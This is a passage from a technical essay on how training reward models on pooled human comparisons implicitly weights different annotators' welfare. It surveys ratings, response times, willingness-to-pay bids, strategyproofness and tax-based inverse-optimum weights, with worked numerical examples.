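Someone with a precision of 0 picks at random, and someone with a very high precision almost always picks the option they prefer. We can infer utilities from choices only relative to noise. Ana picks A about 95% of the time, so we can infer that $\beta_{\text{Ana}}\Delta_{\text{Ana}}$ is about 3, but not the separate values of $\beta_{\text{Ana}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{Ana}}$.

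Now let $q_i$ be person $i$'s share of all the labels that compare A with B. The share of pooled labels that favour A is

$$\mu = \sum_i q_i\,\sigma(\beta_i \Delta_i)$$

With only these two options, the labels are most probable when $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \mu$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. A therefore gets the higher score exactly when $\mu$ is above one half.

For small differences, $\sigma(x)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{x}{4}$, so

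$$\mu \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i q_i\,\beta_i\,\Delta_i$$

Training on pooled comparisons ranks A and B by a weighted sum of people's utilities, where person $i$ has weight $q_i\beta_i$. The precision $\beta_i$ acts as the conversion factor, because multiplying by it expresses each person's utility in units of that person's own noise. The share of labels $q_i$ acts as the priority weight, although nobody chose either number for these purposes.

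The curve flattens for large differences. Someone with a difference of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, and someone with a difference of 30 can't do much better. At differences this large, each label counts as one vote, however much the person cares.

We can also write the pooled share as an exact weighted sum, at the price of letting the weights depend on the differences:

$$\mu - \frac{1}{2} = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad w_i = q_i\,\frac{\sigma(\beta_i\Delta_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\Delta_i}$$

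The next table applies this to the example, with a precision of 1 for everyone.

| Case | Labels favouring A | Ana's implicit weight relative to Ben's | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of +3, −1 and −1 | 49.7% | 0.65 | B |
| All differences a tenth as large | 50.8% | 0.99 | A |
| All differences ten times as large | 33.3% | 0.33 | B |
| Original differences, but Ana supplies twice as many labels as each of the others | 61.1% | 1.31 | A |

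In the first row, training favours B although A has the larger sum of utilities, 3 against 2. Ana's implicit weight has fallen just below 2/3, the value at which the winner switches. If everyone's differences were only 4% smaller, A would win. No fixed list of weights behaves like this, because multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number never changes which option has the larger weighted sum. (The percentages assume unlimited data. With a few hundred labels, luck would largely decide the first two cases.)

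The last row is the easiest to correct because developers can count labels. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a hypothetical review-writing assistant that learns from 5,000 conference reviewers. Reviewers who write more have more influence on it, and they tend to be senior, work at leading institutions and speak English natively. If the assistant then works best for them, they use it more and supply even more data. The developer could instead give every reviewer the same total weight, but this makes the estimates noisier because some reviewers have written very little. Equal shares of labels would still leave Ana's weight at 0.65 because the rest of the difference comes from the shape of the curve.

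### Differences in precision

The usual reward model assigns everyone a precision of 1. When annotators want different things, this is an interpersonal comparison. If Ana picks A 95% of the time and Ben picks B 73% of the time, it implies that Ana has three times as much at stake as Ben. This is close to the rule that counts just-noticeable differences, but nobody has argued for comparing people by giving them all the same precision.

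So tiredness or haste can change the result here too. If hurrying halves Ben and Chloe's precision when they label, they pick B only 62% of the time, the pooled share for A rises to 56.9%, and A wins.

Some models let precision vary. In Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is

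$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(y) - r(y')]\big)$$

where $x$ describes the annotator, for example by age or gender, and $s(x)$ is the precision of people with that description. The method estimates $s$ and $r$ together, which takes two assumptions. First, $s$ must include a known part that isn't zero for everyone. Without it, we could double $s$ and halve $r$ and predict exactly the same choices. Second, all annotators must share one reward function $r$.

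The second assumption removes the differences we hoped to measure. If $r$ ranks A above B for everyone, the model can fit Ben's preference for B only by giving him a negative precision, such as −1/3 compared with Ana's 1. Liu and colleagues interpret a precision of zero or below as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but Ben prefers B only because he likes short answers.

This method also does not equalise people's influence. When it updates the shared reward, it multiplies the effect of each label by the annotator's precision, so the most consistent people have the most influence. This makes sense when there is one right answer. If we let both the reward function and the precision differ freely from person to person, we can again recover only their product from the data. A developer could try to measure Ana's and Ben's precision on questions with known answers, but would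 then have to assume that people are as careful about matters of taste as they are about facts.

### Ranking by average win rate

With more than two responses, pooled training ranks them by Borda score, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training produces this ranking when annotators have different preferences. The underlying equation is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

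The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and lets every response have its own score. At the best fit, no change to a single score can make the labels more probable. This happens only if the model predicts the right average win rate for every response $y$:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is an alternative drawn at random. The expression on the right is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so the response with the higher win rate must have the higher score. A real reward model has too few comparisons and too little flexibility to match every win rate, so this result describes the goal of training, which real models reach only approximately.

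The win rates depend on the alternatives. The next table adds the one-word answers that Ana hates (worth −7 to her and 0.5 each to Ben and Chloe) and the book-length answers that Ben and Chloe hate (worth −9 to each of them and 0 to Ana).

| Responses in the comparisons | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 49.7% | 50.3% | B |
| With one-word answers | 54.1% | 62.6% | B |
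| With book-length answers | 74.0% | 66.8% | A |
| With both | 68.9% | 69.5% | B |
| With both, book-length answers included twice | 76.3% | 72.9% | A |

The last row differs from the one before it only by adding a second, slightly reworded book-length answer that hardly anyone likes. This addition changes the winner because A beats book-length answers more reliably than B does, as Ana is indifferent between B and book-length answers. Equal-variance scaling has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, because the number of paraphrases in the comparisons depends on the sampling procedure as much as on anyone's preferences.

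Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators always pick the response they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. Pooled training therefore does use a common scale, on which Ana's gain from having A instead of B is the share of the other responses that she ranks between them. This scale takes the list of options as given, as zero–one scaling does, but unlike zero–one scaling it ignores how far apart the options are.

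Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing the information would raise average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of the customers would prefer to leave it out, so the assistant learns to omit it.

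If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right. The labels would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the labels can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit is general, and that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal average utility. They also show that pooled training does rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average look like random noise, independent from one response to the next and with the same distribution for each. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because family income causes the deviations and makes them large for one particular response.

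Developers can at least detect disagreement in pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. A low figure like this is a sign that a single score hides a conflict, but developers can't use it to work out whose gain is larger.

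According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers go further and reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all label the same comparison and choose decisively, the majority verdict is B, and the reward model is not trained on Ana's label.

### A randomly chosen annotator for each query

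*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a system trained on pooled comparisons gives each person the same expected utility as a simple lottery would. For each query, the lottery picks one of the annotators who labelled it, with probability proportional to the number of labels each supplied, and gives the answer that annotator would choose.

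They assume that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, such as length or politeness, and that the system faces the same mix of queries after training as during it. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two responses to query $z$. Person $i$'s difference in utility is then $\alpha_z^\top\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ lists how much that person cares about each feature. If $\hat\theta$ is the fitted reward model and $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first response, the best fit satisfies

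$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta) - \mu_z\big)\,\alpha_z^\top\theta_i\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every person } i$$

The first factor is the gap between the probability that the system gives the first response and the probability that a randomly drawn annotator would choose it. The gap can be large on a particular query, but under the equation, each person's resulting gains and losses must cancel out over all queries.

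This makes the implicit priority weights easier to see. If everyone is decisive, each query becomes a vote in which people's votes count in proportion to their labels on that query. Someone who labels most of the medical prompts has most of the say on medical prompts and perhaps none on poetry. (If everyone's share of the labels is the same on every query, the lottery is equivalent to random dictatorship, a voting method that lets one randomly drawn person decide.)

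The lottery describes a system that chooses between responses as often as the reward model predicts annotators would. Reinforcement learning can favour the higher-reward response much more strongly. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{k\,r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $k$ is the strength of the optimisation. If A and B start out equally likely in the example, A gets its pooled share of 49.7% at a strength of 1 but only 22% at a strength of 100, although the annotators are almost evenly split.

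People who understand the procedure can also gain by exaggerating. If Ana picks A every time instead of 95% of the time, A's pooled share rises to 51.3% and A wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when annotators choose noisily, anyone who provides some of the labels benefits from reporting stronger preferences than they have. If Ben and Chloe respond by always picking B, A's share falls to 33.3%. Nobody can then exaggerate further, and the labels no longer show how strongly each person prefers one option to the other.

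Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer could correct the weights by counting some people's labels more than others'. With suitable label weights for each person on each query, pooled training can reproduce any weighted average of people's utilities. If every annotator's labels count equally, it can reproduce at most one of these averages, whatever mix of queries the developer uses.

In the example, an equally weighted average of the differences is 1/3, which corresponds to a pooled share of 58.3% for A. To reach that share, the developer would have to give Ana's labels 46% of the total weight instead of 33%. If everyone's differences were twice as large, her labels would need 62%. So the right label weights depend on how much everyone has at stake in each query, measured on a common scale. A developer who already knows these stakes can use label weights to implement the desired welfare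 weights, but can't use them to find out what the welfare weights should be.

### Four datasets

How much all this matters in practice depends on how people's preferences differ. If everyone's $\theta_i$ were a positive multiple of everyone else's, they would all rank every pair of responses the same way, and any positive weights would lead to the same system. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated $\theta_i$ separately for each participant in four datasets:

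- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney.
- In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose who should receive donated food.
- Moral Machine asked people whom a vehicle should spare in an accident.
- Community Alignment contains comparisons of language model responses. The analysis used 2,387 of its annotators.

| Dataset | How people mainly differ | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions of new choices | Average lead of the majority (percentage points) |
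|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Size of preferences | 480 | 87.8% | 66 |
| Food donations | Size of preferences | 45 | 79.5% | 52 |
| Community Alignment | Direction of preferences | 57 | 74.5% | 60 |
| Moral Machine | Direction of preferences | 69 | 60.1% | 41 |

In the kidney and food data, most people agreed on whether each feature should count for or against someone but disagreed on how much. In the other two datasets, many people disagreed on whether a feature should count for or against someone at all.

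The last column only partly supports the expectation that people who agree on direction will agree on more of the actual choices, since the majority's lead is smaller in the food data than in Community Alignment. Two people can both want to favour poorer recipients and nearer ones, yet disagree about a poor recipient who lives far away. Such differences in the relative size of the weights are real, because a person's choices show how that person trades one feature against another. But the estimated overall size of $\theta_i$ does not distinguish someone with strong preferences from someone who is merely consistent, because Wojtowicz and colleagues use a single precision for everyone.

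The Moral Machine result is the weakest of the four. The estimates for each person predicted only 60% of new choices correctly, and their log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 1.005. A model that always gave both options a 50% chance would do better, with about 0.69. With 20 features and about 69 choices per person, some of the apparent disagreement about direction is probably estimation error. Community Alignment, the dataset closest to what developers use, provides stronger evidence, with a log loss of 0.512.

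In a simulation with Community Alignment's annotators at high precision, pooled training left some of them worse off than if the system had chosen between responses by coin toss. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's utility scale, since rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain. An equally weighted sum also left some annotators worse off than a coin toss.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also influence the weights earlier, by deciding whose labels to collect. Choosing the queries that teach the model most is itself a decision about whose preferences it learns, as Machine Learning from Human Preferences points out. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, makes the decision explicit. If $U_i$ is the current accuracy of person $i$'s labels, from 0 to 1, its method values replacing one more of that person's simulated labels with a real one roughly in proportion to

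$$\text{expected reduction in error} \times p_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

The developer names a group in advance, and its members get a higher priority $p_i$. The parameter $\rho$ controls how much extra weight goes to people whose labels are currently inaccurate. With $\rho = 1$ they get none, and with $\rho = -5$ a person whose accuracy is 0.8 gets 1.56 times the weight of a person at 0.9. The method repeatedly picks the label with the highest estimated value, which gives the best possible selection for the budget if the estimates are right.

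In the main tests, the developer could buy real labels for 20% of the comparisons, and the named group was a random tenth of the people. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the group's priority raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. The group then received more than a third of the budget, and accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-represented people. Combining double priority with $\rho = -5$ gave the group a smaller gain, about 4 points over equal priority with $\rho = 1$, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

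The priorities had much less effect on the trained model. In two of the datasets, the researchers trained models under four different settings of $p_i$ and $\rho$. For people whose labels were in the training data, accuracy on average, for the named group and for the worst-represented people each varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Choosing labels by this method instead of at random raised accuracy by at least 0.37 points.

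One likely reason is that simulated labels fill the gaps, so every person contributes the same number of comparisons whatever the priorities are. The training data also include a profile of each person, so the model can learn to predict different answers for Ana and Ben instead of one answer for both. These tests used synthetic preferences, and real people may be harder to simulate. Even so, a developer who gave a group double priority when buying labels shouldn't assume the finished model gives the group double weight.

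## Do richer kinds of feedback make people's gains comparable?

Richer feedback can show much more about a person than a single comparison, including how strongly they prefer one output to another relative to their other preferences. But it can't show whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's unless we assume that something is the same for both, such as the meaning of a rating or the value of a dollar. Every method proposed so far makes such an assumption, often in a step that looks purely technical.

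### Two comparisons, or the best of three

If half of all labels favour A over B and each label comes from a different person, then according to Halpern and colleagues we can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or the population is evenly split between people with strong opposite preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines more generally whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, indifference that a forced choice hides, or both.

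Asking each person to choose between A and B twice helps, because an indifferent person repeats their first answer only half the time, while someone with a strong preference nearly always repeats it.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a more general result. They assume that person $i$'s utility from a response is $\theta_i \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the response's features and $\theta_i$ lists how much the person cares about each. They also assume that the developer can find two responses that differ by any chosen mix of features. Two comparisons per person, varied across people, then identify the whole distribution of $\theta$ in the population, including, for example, the share of people who like long, formal answers. One comparison per person is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong and "strong" means the same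 gap in utility for everyone.

One ordinary comparison per person identifies the average $\theta$, and therefore the response with the highest average utility, though not the whole distribution. Ge and colleagues give every $\theta_i$ a length of 1, since a person's rankings don't depend on that length. This assumption is why their result doesn't contradict the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal average utility.

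To see the effect, let $q$ be the difference in features between two responses, drawn at random from all directions. Let $z_i(q)$ be 1 if person $i$ picks the first response and −1 otherwise. On average over all directions,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[z_i(q)\,q\big] = k\,\frac{\theta_i}{\lVert\theta_i\rVert}$$

where $k$ is the same positive constant for everyone, because the parts of $q$ at right angles to $\theta_i$ cancel out. If we double how much Ana cares about every feature, the right-hand side stays the same. The answers can therefore give us the average of people's preferences only after we have scaled each person's list to the same length.

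This is a common scale like any other, and it can change the result. In the college assistant example, information about the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Suppose the only other feature is a friendly tone, worth 1 unit to the low-income customers.

| What a friendly tone is worth to high-income customers | Average value of the grant information, original units | The same average with every list scaled to length 1 |
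|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.37 |

In the first row, the method leads the assistant to include the information, which is an improvement on pooled training. In the second row, the high-income customers care little about anything the assistant does, so scaling inflates their mild annoyance and the assistant omits the information.

Ge and colleagues also want to penalise inequality, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. This requires comparable levels as well as comparable gains, because adding a constant to all of Ana's utilities could change the standard deviation. The formula $\theta_i \cdot \phi$ has no constant, so it gives everyone a utility of 0 for a response whose features are all 0. But the features are numbers inside a language model, and there is no reason to think that their zero point is related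 to welfare.

Annotators could also choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, these choices identify the average utility of every response and all the correlations between these utilities, once we fix one overall scale. Suppose there are two almost identical long answers and one short one, and each pair splits people evenly. Pairwise labels are then the same whether or not tastes for the long answers are correlated, but best-of-three choices differ. If people's tastes for the three answers are unrelated and vary equally, each answer is the favourite of a third of people. If everyone who likes one long answer also likes the other, the short answer is the favourite of half and each long answer of about a quarter.

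The overall scale is harmless because it multiplies everyone's utilities by the same number. But we could also double the utilities of only the people who prefer the short answer. They would make the same choices, yet the short answer's average utility would rise. The theorem excludes this only because the new utilities would no longer follow a normal distribution. The comparison between people's utilities therefore depends on assuming a normal distribution, and we have no reason to think welfare follows one.

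### Ratings

Adding up numerical ratings can favor the wrong option if people use the scale differently, even though ratings look like a more direct measure. Suppose Ana rates A at 90 and B at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Ben and Chloe both rate A at 45 and B at 65. A wins by 180 points to 160. But if Ana spreads her ratings out twice as much as the others for the same difference in welfare, her gap of 60 should count as 30. B then wins, because Ben and Chloe's gaps in its favor add up to 40.

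Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries to correct for such habits. The method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and predicts person $i$'s rating of response $x$ as

$$\text{rating}_i(x) = \alpha_i\,r(x) + \beta_i$$

The slope $\alpha_i$ is how far a person's ratings move when the model's score rises by 1, and the offset $\beta_i$ is how generously they rate overall. Each person gives few ratings, so the method moves every estimate towards the population average, and moves it further when there is less data. Raj tested it on 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The typical error in predicting new ratings was 23.3 points, 8.58% lower than the 25.5 points from using one slope and offset for everybody.

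Most of that improvement is irrelevant to welfare weights because it comes from correcting the offsets, and an offset, like the constant $b$, can't affect which policy has the larger total. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting offsets and slopes also doesn't change how any one person ranks two responses, provided the slope is positive, so the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.3% with and without the correction.

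The slope could act as a conversion factor, but it combines several things. Ana may have a steep slope because she uses the scale freely, because good answers matter more to her, or because she shares the average annotator's tastes. Someone who dislikes what most people like will have a slope near zero or below it. Raj reports that slopes on PRISM differ mainly because people's values differ, and much less because of noise in the ratings. Dividing each person's ratings by their slope would therefore remove real differences between people as well as differences in how they use the scale. Raj aims to predict ratings, which doesn't require knowing why a slope is steep.

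The correction also increased the error for 28.1% of raters, and Raj warns that it could pull the unusual views of underrepresented groups towards the average if their members supply few ratings. A developer could not reliably infer people's slopes or offsets from their demographic groups instead. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a clear relationship with slopes or offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

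We could instead tell everyone that 0 means the worst answer they can imagine and 100 the best. That would make the numbers easier to interpret, but it amounts to zero–one scaling.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Response times are not choices, so the proofs that choices can't reveal intensity don't exclude learning something from them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. An annotator gathers noisy evidence about which of two responses is better. The running total drifts towards the better one at a rate $v$, which is the difference in utility, and the annotator answers when the total reaches $b$ on one side or $-b$ on the other. This gives

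$$P(\text{better response}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

With $b = 1$ and time in the model's own units:

| Difference in utility ($v$) | Chance of picking the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 15 | nearly 100% | 0.07 |
| 150 | nearly 100% | 0.007 |

The first two rows match Ben's and Ana's choices in the example. In the last two rows, the choices are practically the same, but the response times still differ by a factor of ten. Response times could therefore recover information that is missing from choices once people are decisive.

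Echenique and colleagues first estimate $b$ from how rare very fast answers are, since a higher boundary makes them rarer. They then turn each choice and response time into an estimate of $v$ that is too noisy to use for one person but correct on average. With enough people, the average of these estimates approaches the true average difference in utility, even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. In simulations and in data on choices involving payments at different dates, the method did about as well as one given the true boundary. The standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so we don't yet know how well the method would work in that setting.

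The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues say amounts to assuming that everyone has the same choice precision. Suppose Ben is hasty and stops at a boundary of 0.5. When the options differ in utility by 0.5, he takes 0.24 units of time on average. A careful annotator with a boundary of 1 would be that fast only if the difference were about 4, so the method could overestimate the strength of Ben's preference by a factor of eight. Slow reading causes a similar problem, though Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for the time people need to take in the options.

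Repeated observations of Ben's choices and response times would reveal that he is hasty, but they wouldn't put his welfare on Ana's scale, because the model also sets everyone's noise to the same size and measures utility relative to it. Echenique and colleagues present their approach as a way out of Arrow's theorem through measuring intensity. Sen showed that measuring intensity isn't enough for that unless people's units are comparable, and here the units are comparable only because the model assumes that everyone has the same boundary and noise.

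### Willingness to pay

Developers can also ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need such data because ordinal labels, which record only which response is better, can't determine which model is best.

The proof compares two models, one that gives the better answer to a medical question and another that gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two possible preferences agree on which answers are better, but one puts more weight on medicine and the other on poetry. Both produce the same labels, so any training method that uses only those labels chooses the same model for both, and that choice is wrong for one of them. Knowing how often people choose each response doesn't solve the problem, because people would almost always pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same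 response with one, and would avoid dangerous medical advice just as consistently.

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 bids from five labellers, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than collecting ordinary labels. A model trained on the bids predicted new bids with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on ordinal labels. The model trained on bids had an obvious advantage in this test, but the result shows that the bids are more than noise.

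A smaller experiment provides better evidence that bids measure what people care about. Whitfill and Slocum compared models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on bids favoured the model that labellers preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinal labels. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, bids favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and ordinal labels did so 33% of the time.

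These results concern trade-offs within one set of preferences. Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising only the developer's preference, not trying to combine the preferences of different people. They divide each labeller's bids by that labeller's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the preference it represents. This is true for one preference. If the five labellers are imperfect guides to what the developer wants, the division is a sensible way to combine their answers.

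If the labellers are people whose own welfare counts, dividing each person's bids by their standard deviation is equal-variance scaling. Suppose Ana bids \$30, \$60 and \$90 for three improvements, and Ben bids \$10, \$20 and \$30 for the same ones. Ana's standard deviation is three times Ben's, so their bids are identical after the division. This removes a distortion if Ana bids more because she is richer, but if she cares three times as much, it removes the difference we wanted to measure. Whitfill and Slocum note that the combined bids have a smooth distribution with a single peak after the division, and see no sign of a problem with combining labellers. But the division gives everyone's bids the same spread however much they care, so the result can't show that they care equally.

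Leaving the bids in dollars doesn't help either. Suppose a rich person bids \$30 for A and a poor person bids \$10 for B. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the poor person, the rich person gains more (30 versus 20). If it is worth five times as much, the poor person gains more (50 versus 30). The bids are the same in both cases, so income weights would have to come from another source. Whitfill and Slocum assume that money has a constant value for a labeller, which makes a \$5 improvement worth five \$1 improvements to that person, but this doesn't imply that \$5 is worth the same to two labellers.

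Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could ask for bids out of a fixed budget, or infer the intensity of preferences from choices between lotteries. If everyone had the same budget of tokens, wealth would no longer matter, but someone with little at stake would have as many tokens as someone with a lot at stake. Lotteries would still measure the strength of a person's preferences only relative to that person's other preferences.

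### Why exaggeration pays

The methods so far all assume honest answers. With ordinary labels, Ana can exaggerate only by choosing A more consistently than her preference warrants, but once the size of her answer counts, she can exaggerate as far as the scale allows. Suppose the assistant follows whichever policy has the higher total of stated bids, and nobody has to pay.

| Stated bids | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
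|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: Ana \$30, Ben \$10, Chloe \$10 | 30 | 20 | A |
| Ben claims \$25 | 30 | 35 | B |
| Ana responds by claiming \$50 | 50 | 35 | A |
| Everyone claims the maximum, \$100 | 100 | 200 | B |

The bids in the last row contain no more information than a majority vote. Annotators can abuse response times in the same way if they learn that fast answers count for more.

Dividing by each person's spread limits how much they can exaggerate but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Suppose Ben honestly bids \$10 for B over A and \$10 on a second question, and we scale each person's bids so that their squares add up to 1. Each of his bids then counts as 0.71. If he pretends not to care about the second question, his bid for B counts as 1. He gives up his influence on the second question, but he loses nothing by that if he expects to get his way there anyway.

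Real payments can make honesty worthwhile. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, anyone whose bid changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the net loss this causes the others. If Ben claims \$25 and the others are honest, he changes the winner from A to B. That costs Ana \$30 and gains Chloe \$10, so he pays \$20 for something worth \$10 to him and would do better to tell the truth. However, the mechanism only gives people a reason to be honest about how much an outcome is worth to them in dollars. We would still have to decide what a dollar is worth to each of them.

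*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem without payments. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that existing RLHF methods aren't strategyproof, and that a single strategic person among $k$ can make the policy substantially misaligned. It also proves that any strategyproof method must perform $k$ times worse than the best policy.

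Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on the median that is approximately strategyproof. In the example, the mean difference in utility between A and B is 1/3, which favours A, and the median is −1, which favours B. If Ana reports 300 instead of 3, the mean rises to about 99 but the median stays at −1. But the median would also stay at −1 if her gain really were 300. They show that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and labels grow, if the data cover the relevant responses well enough, so the loss need not always be as large as a factor of $k$. Drawing one annotator at random and following that person's wishes also removes the incentive to lie, but it too ignores how strongly people feel.

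Paid contractors who will never use the system have little reason to exaggerate. The risk of exaggeration is greater when the raters are users, companies or political groups who care about the result. But even if all the feedback were honest, the assumptions in the last column of this table would still have to be settled in some other way.

| Kind of feedback | What it identifies | What we must still assume to compare people |
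|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons per person | How preference types are distributed, if utility depends linearly on known features | Everyone's list of preferences has the same length |
| Best-of-three choices | The average utility of each response and how tastes go together | Utilities follow a normal distribution across people |
| Numerical ratings | Each person's offset and slope relative to a shared reward model | A point means the same to everyone, or we know why slopes differ |
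| Response times | The average difference in utility, measured against the noise in people's decisions | Everyone has the same boundary and noise, and the resulting unit means the same welfare for everyone |
| Stated willingness to pay | How each person trades one improvement against another, if bids are honest | A dollar is worth the same to everyone, or everyone's bids should have the same spread |

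## Can weights be inferred from decisions that favour one person over another?

A decision that gives something to one person at another's expense contains the comparison that is missing from people's choices for themselves. Suppose a judge has to divide benefits between Ana and Ben, and is indifferent between one more unit of utility for Ana and two more for Ben. If the judge ranks options by a weighted sum, both gains must raise the sum by the same amount:

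$$w_{\text{Ana}} \times 1 = w_{\text{Ben}} \times 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_{\text{Ana}}}{w_{\text{Ben}}} = 2$$

We can therefore infer the ratio of the combined weights from the judge's decisions, given the scales we used for the utilities. But we still can't tell from those decisions whether Ana's units are twice as large as Ben's or her welfare has twice the priority.

People rarely report exact indifference, so researchers usually look for the point where a judge switches. If the judge prefers one unit for Ana to 1.9 units for Ben but not to 2.1, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is between 1.9 and 2.1. With three people, we can also check whether fixed weights describe the judge. If Ana's weight is twice Ben's and Ben's is three times Chloe's, then Ana's should be six times Chloe's. If the judge instead treats one unit for Ana as equal to four for Chloe, the judge either isn't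 using a weighted sum with fixed weights or is making mistakes.

### When the combined weight is enough

If a developer wants an assistant to make the same decisions as this judge, they can use the ratio of 2 without knowing where it comes from, as long as the scales and people's circumstances stay the same. If a scale changes and the developer knows about it, they can adjust the weights to match.

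The split matters when a change affects only one of the factors. Suppose the judge is indifferent between giving \$1 to Ana and \$2 to Ben. The reason might be that Ana is poorer, so a dollar benefits her twice as much. Or the judge might think she has earned priority by caring for a sick parent for years. Now Ana finds a job that pays as much as Ben's. The ratio should fall to 1 if her poverty explained it, but stay at 2 if her years of caring did. The two explanations also differ in what they imply for other goods. If the judge can spare only one of them an hour of pain, Ana's low income is no reason to choose her, but her claim to priority is still as good a reason as before.

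An assistant constantly faces new circumstances and new kinds of choices, and a developer who knows only the combined weight can't tell how to apply it to them. To separate the weight given to each person's welfare from how much that person gains, the developer needs information about the gains from a source other than the judge's decisions.

### Weights implied by a tax schedule

Governments trade some people's gains against others' losses whenever they set income taxes. Tax theorists usually start from a list of welfare weights and work out the best tax schedule. Economists who study the "inverse optimum" instead infer the weights that would make the actual schedule the best one.

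Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, did this for the United States with the full set of income tax returns from 2012. The calculation depends on what it costs the government to make people with income $y$ better off by \$1 through a tax cut:

$$g(y) = 1 + FE(y)$$

The cost would be \$1 if nobody changed their behaviour. The fiscal externality, $FE(y)$, is the amount that changes in behaviour add to the cost, and it is negative if they reduce the cost. Hendren estimates that the cost is about \$0.65 for people with high incomes, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more and pay some of the money back in tax. For people with the lowest incomes, the estimate is about \$1.15, because they adjust their earnings to receive a larger tax credit.

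Now suppose the government wants to give a poor person \$1 and make a rich person pay for it. It needs \$1.15 to do this, and it raises only \$0.65 for each dollar by which it makes the rich person worse off, so the rich person loses \$1.15/0.65, or about \$1.77. A government that thought the poor person's \$1 mattered more than the rich person's \$1.77 would redistribute more, and one that thought it mattered less would redistribute less. If the existing schedule is the best one by the government's own standards, the weight on the poor person's dollar must be about 1.77 times the weight on the rich person's.

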